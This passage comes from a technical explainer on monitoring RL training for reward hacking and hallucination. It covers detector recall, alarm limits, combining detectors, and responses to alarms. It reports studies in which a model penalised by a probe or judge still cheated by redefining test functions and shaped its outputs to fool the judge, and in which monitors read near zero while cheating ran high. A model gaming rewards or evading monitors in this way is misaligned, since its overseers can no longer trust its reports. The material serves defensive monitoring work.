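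A lack of alarms can also mislead. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines a language model that judged the work of transaction agents and had a recall of only about 0.2. In one case the judge reported no defects. The paper points out that this sets no limit on the true defect rate unless people have independently labelled some of the outputs.

### Watching a training run

Monitoring a training run is easier than judging single outputs, because the developer only has to notice a change in the number of alarms. The table shows how many alarms to expect from the same detector in a batch of 1,024 outputs.

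| Failure rate | Real alarms | False alarms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 10.2 | 11 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 10.1 | 19 |
| 5% | 46.1 | 9.7 | 56 |

The false alarms barely change, so nearly all of the rise from 11 to 56 comes from new failures. If outputs fail independently, the normal count has a standard deviation of about 3.3, and a limit three standard deviations above the average is 21. A failure rate of 5% would push the count above this limit almost every time. A rate of 1% usually would not, but adding up the counts from ten batches makes rates down to about 0.45% detectable.

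Samples for the same prompt tend to fail together, so the count varies more than calculated. The developer should run the starting model on several batches and use the observed variation instead.

The comparison should also be made separately for each prompt type and language. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 outputs are in one language, and failures in that language rise to 20%. The total is then about 20 alarms, still under the limit, but the count for that language rises from an average of about 0.5 to more than 9. Separate counts also prevent false alarms from a change in the mix of prompts, such as a batch with many requests for songs, whose refrains trigger the repetition check. But more counts produce more chance alarms. With 20 groups of this size, some group would reach four alarms by chance about once in 20 batches, but five only about once in 200.

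These figures assume that recall stays at 90%, but training can produce failures unlike those in the test set. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's hidden states, to detect hallucination. The probe's recall was 68% on the data it was trained on but only about 30% on the failures that emerged when they trained a model on a reward. Batch monitoring can tolerate some of this loss. At 30% recall, a 5% failure rate still produces about 25 alarms per batch, above the limit of 21.

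### Why thresholds don't transfer

The rule of flagging translations with chrF scores below 1% came from research on unfamiliar kinds of text, and it flagged only 2 of Guerreiro and colleagues' 1.3 million translations. It probably failed on their clean, familiar text because the model's hallucinations were mostly fluent English, and almost any two English sentences share short sequences of letters such as "the".

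A fixed score therefore means different things for different models and texts, so a percentile is safer. Guerreiro and colleagues set each detector's threshold at about the worst 0.4% of its scores, and recommend calculating it on clean text of the kind the model will translate. A sample of 10,000 translations, with only 40 beyond the threshold, gave nearly the same thresholds as the full data. For a language with 500 available outputs, the worst 0.4% is two outputs, which is too few to set a threshold.

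In a training run, the developer should calculate the percentile once, on the starting model's outputs, and keep the threshold fixed. If the developer recalculated it for each new version of the model, the detector would flag 0.4% of outputs every time, however bad they had become.

A detector that works well on one dataset may also fail on another. The attention detector based on optimal transport did well on the German-English corpus, but Dale and colleagues found it close to chance at detecting hallucinations in their larger set of languages. For chat models, the judges in RH-Detect varied in accuracy between source datasets, so a developer should test a judge on labelled responses to the prompts it will monitor.

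### Combining detectors

Two detectors used together can raise an alarm when either one flags an output (the union) or only when both do (the intersection). The table shows the effect on the same million outputs if each detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate | Outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
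| One detector | 90% | 1% | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| Union | 99% | 1.99% | 20,870 | 4.7% |
| Intersection | 81% | 0.01% | 910 | 89% |

The intersection looks far better, but its advantage depends on the assumptions. False alarms remain when both detectors flag the same harmless feature, such as an unusual name. The intersection also misses any kind of failure that either detector misses, which is why Guerreiro and colleagues' COMET-QE filter discarded most of the hallucinations that sequence log-probability had found.

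Their data also support requiring agreement between detectors, because several detectors usually flagged the same hallucination, while correct translations that raised alarms were usually flagged by only one. If each detector has been shown to catch the same kind of failure, it is therefore reasonable to raise an alarm only when all of them agree. If they catch different kinds of failure, such as copying and repetition, the developer needs to raise an alarm when any one of them does.

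A third option is to add the scores. In *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) put the scores on a common scale, using each detector's lowest and highest values on a reference set, and then summed them. They also tried taking the largest rescaled score, which works much like a union. In the table, false-positive rates are at 90% recall, and the multilingual results cover translation to and from English for five languages with plentiful text.

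| Detector | German–English AUROC | False positives | Multilingual AUROC | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 26.9% | 88.8 | 35.0% |
| Sequence log-probability | 83.4 | 59.0% | 86.7 | 28.9% |
| Largest rescaled score | 91.6 | 26.4% | 80.7 | 41.5% |
| Sum of all detectors | 94.1 | 17.1% | 91.2 | 28.9% |

The sum had the best AUROC on both datasets. On the multilingual data, however, it produced as many false positives as sequence log-probability alone, so its advantage there is at other thresholds. About 1,000 reference outputs were enough to set the scales. After reward training, the model's own confidence may no longer be informative. If it isn't, a developer should leave it out of the sum or take it from the frozen starting model.

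### Responding to an alarm

#### Replacing the output

The mildest response to an alarm is to generate several alternative translations and keep the best one. Guerreiro and colleagues' version, DeHallucinator, raised the share of correct translations among those flagged from 33% to 85%. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct, so a false alarm does little harm beyond using extra computing time. With the detector that raises 10,890 alarms per million outputs, generating ten alternatives per alarm would increase the number of translations generated by about 11%.

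Replacing a flagged output with another sample works when failures are accidents, but if training has made the failure the model's usual output, most alternatives will fail too. The chance that all ten samples for a source fail is about 0.1% when half of its samples are failures, and about 60% when 95% are. The faulty reward must also not be used to choose among the alternatives, because it would select the exploit whenever one was available. Generating the alternatives with the starting model avoids failures learned in training, but loses any real improvement that training made to those outputs.

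#### Stopping early

A developer who saves the model at regular intervals can return to the last version from before the alarms rose. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when their outlier share rises sharply. Stopping keeps the improvement made so far, and the developer doesn't need to understand the exploit. But it also gives up any further improvement, and training again on the same reward is likely to produce the same fault.

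#### Penalising flagged outputs

Subtracting a penalty from the reward of every flagged output lets training continue, but it makes the detector part of the reward. If $a(x,y)$ is 1 for a flagged output and 0 otherwise, the model now maximises

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)-\lambda\,a(x,y)$$

where $\lambda$ is the size of the penalty. An exploit that the detector misses keeps its full reward. Suppose 10% of outputs are exploits and the detector flags nine tenths of them. Training could eliminate the flagged kind and increase the missed kind from 1% of outputs to 40%. Real alarms would fall from 9% of outputs to zero while exploitation quadrupled. The mixed-language output that followed Liu and colleagues' word-alignment reward, and that their language check often missed, is a small example from translation.

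Wong and colleagues penalised Qwen3-4B in three tasks for outputs flagged by a probe or a language-model judge. In the main task, the model writes programs but can also redefine the function that tests them. Most runs with a penalty still ended in cheating. Under the judge's penalty, the share of cheating programs with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and the share that printed labelled test cases rose from 5% to 21%. Both features made the judge more likely to accept the program.

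A detector's accuracy before training did not reliably predict how well it would work as a penalty. A simulated detector that made random errors did at least as well as the real probe and judge, even at 70% accuracy. A model can learn to exploit systematic errors but not random ones. Four judges with similar validation scores also performed differently in training, where the more capable ones lost less accuracy.

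How the detector was used in training also mattered. Larger penalties suppressed cheating more effectively but increased the model's incentive to evade the detector. When the penalty was proportional to the detector's score, 40% of runs at the largest setting collapsed into wrong answers. Dropping flagged outputs from training instead of penalising them stopped the model from shifting its hidden states to evade the probe, but the model could still cheat in ways the probe had always missed. With the judge, dropping outputs instead of penalising them made no difference.

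In another task, the exploit was hallucination. The model wrote short biographies and was rewarded for the number of facts, their accuracy and the quality of the text. It learned to add many facts at the expense of accuracy. A simple penalty from either detector did not reduce this. A more capable judge with a lower threshold, combined with easier prompts, fully suppressed it, while the improved probe reduced it only slightly.

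A developer who uses a detector in training therefore needs a separate check that is not used in training. Zhou and Tao (2026) found in *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* that the share of outputs that cheated ranged from 9% to 94% across runs whose typical score on the training detector was zero. Another judge of the same kind may not be enough, because when Wong and colleagues' training judge lost 43% of its accuracy, three judges not used in training lost 30% to 34%. The separate check should work differently, for example by running hidden tests on a program or having a bilingual reader compare a translation with its source.

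#### Retraining the reward

The remaining response is to correct the reward. *RIVAL* does this for Chinese-English video subtitles. Its reward model learned to prefer GPT-4o's translations to those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model to be trained, and did so 99.5% of the time. Training against it still taught the Qwen model to add content that was not in the source, because the reward model had learned only to recognise the starting model's mistakes. According to GPT-4o's ratings, the Qwen model first came closer to the good translations and then moved away again, while the reward kept rising.

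*RIVAL* therefore alternates between training the translator and training the reward model. After each round, the current translator produces new translations, and the reward model learns to rank GPT-4o's above them. Some translations from earlier rounds stay in the data so that the reward model keeps ranking old mistakes low. The method needs no detector because it uses all of the translator's current outputs, not only flagged ones, but it needs a better translation of every source.

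For news text, the researchers also tried having the reward model predict BLEU as well. The table gives GPT-4o's average rating for the subtitles and the BLEU score for Chinese-English news.

| Stage | Subtitle rating | News BLEU, ranking only | News BLEU, with predicted BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.13 | 25.60 | 25.60 |
| Ordinary training on the better translations | 3.46 | 32.22 | 32.22 |
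| First reward model | 3.26 | 28.32 | 29.52 |
| Reward retrained once | 3.68 | 27.65 | 32.90 |
| Reward retrained twice | 3.53 | 26.73 | 33.42 |

One round of retraining the reward improved the subtitles more than ordinary training did, but a second round undid part of the gain. On news text, BLEU fell in each later round when the reward used ranking alone and rose when the reward included predicted BLEU. The method also made translation worse in languages outside the training data. German-English BLEU fell from 36.85 to 35.25 in the version with predicted BLEU, though ordinary training lowered it further, to 34.69. The subtitle ratings deserve some caution because GPT-4o both wrote the translations the model was learning to match and graded the results.

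### A monitoring plan for a chat model

Suppose a developer is about to tune a chat model on a learned reward for 1,000 steps, with 128 prompts per batch and eight responses per prompt. The developer saves a frozen copy of the starting model and runs it on 20 batches to find the normal level and variation of every count. The developer also keeps 500 prompts and a second scorer out of training. The second scorer is built on a different language model from the reward.

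A search for exploits by prompt optimisation is worth running before the first training step. One language model repeatedly rewrites another's instructions to raise the second model's reward, without changing its parameters. Biddulph and Carroll (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, tried this on three tasks with known faults in their rewards. When an optimised prompt led to frequent exploitation, it usually described the exploit in plain language, for example by telling the model to agree with users who trust AI. Deleting those instructions reduced exploitation and raised true performance. The search takes comparatively little compute, since reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many model runs to reach its final reward. It may miss exploits, and in most of the experiments the optimiser was explicitly told to look for them, but a person can read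 the resulting prompt in minutes.

| When | What to check | What counts as an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Every batch | Repetition, reply language, length relative to the starting model, and the frozen model's log-probability, counted by prompt type and language | A count above its limit in two batches in a row |
| Every ten batches | Phrases that have become more frequent across unrelated prompts | A rise that appears in both halves of the prompts |
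| Every 50 steps | The second scorer on the held-back prompts, and a judge that compares old and new responses without knowing which is which | The second score falls while the reward rises, or the judge prefers the old responses |
| Every 50 steps | People read 60 responses | Readers find a recurring fault that is more common than in the starting model |

The 60 responses should include 20 that the automatic checks flagged, 20 on which the reward and the second scorer disagree most, and 20 chosen at random from the rest. Readers should see all 60 without scores, mixed with responses from the starting model. The random 20 are the only part of the plan that can reveal a fault nobody thought to check for. Over the whole run, these random samples add up to 400 responses. If none of them is a failure, the average failure rate among the responses they were drawn from is probably below 0.75%.

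When an automatic check raises an alarm, the developer first repeats it on the same responses and has people read those that contributed most to the alarm. Pinterest's team handles sudden rises in the same way, since labelling errors tend to inflate the measured rate of rare events. If the readers confirm the fault, the developer pauses training and checks whether the reward scores the bad responses above sound alternatives. If it does, the developer returns to the last saved version that the readers found sound, corrects the reward with new human comparisons that include the exploit, and resumes training. The developer keeps the old limits and still leaves the second scorer and the held-back prompts out of the reward.
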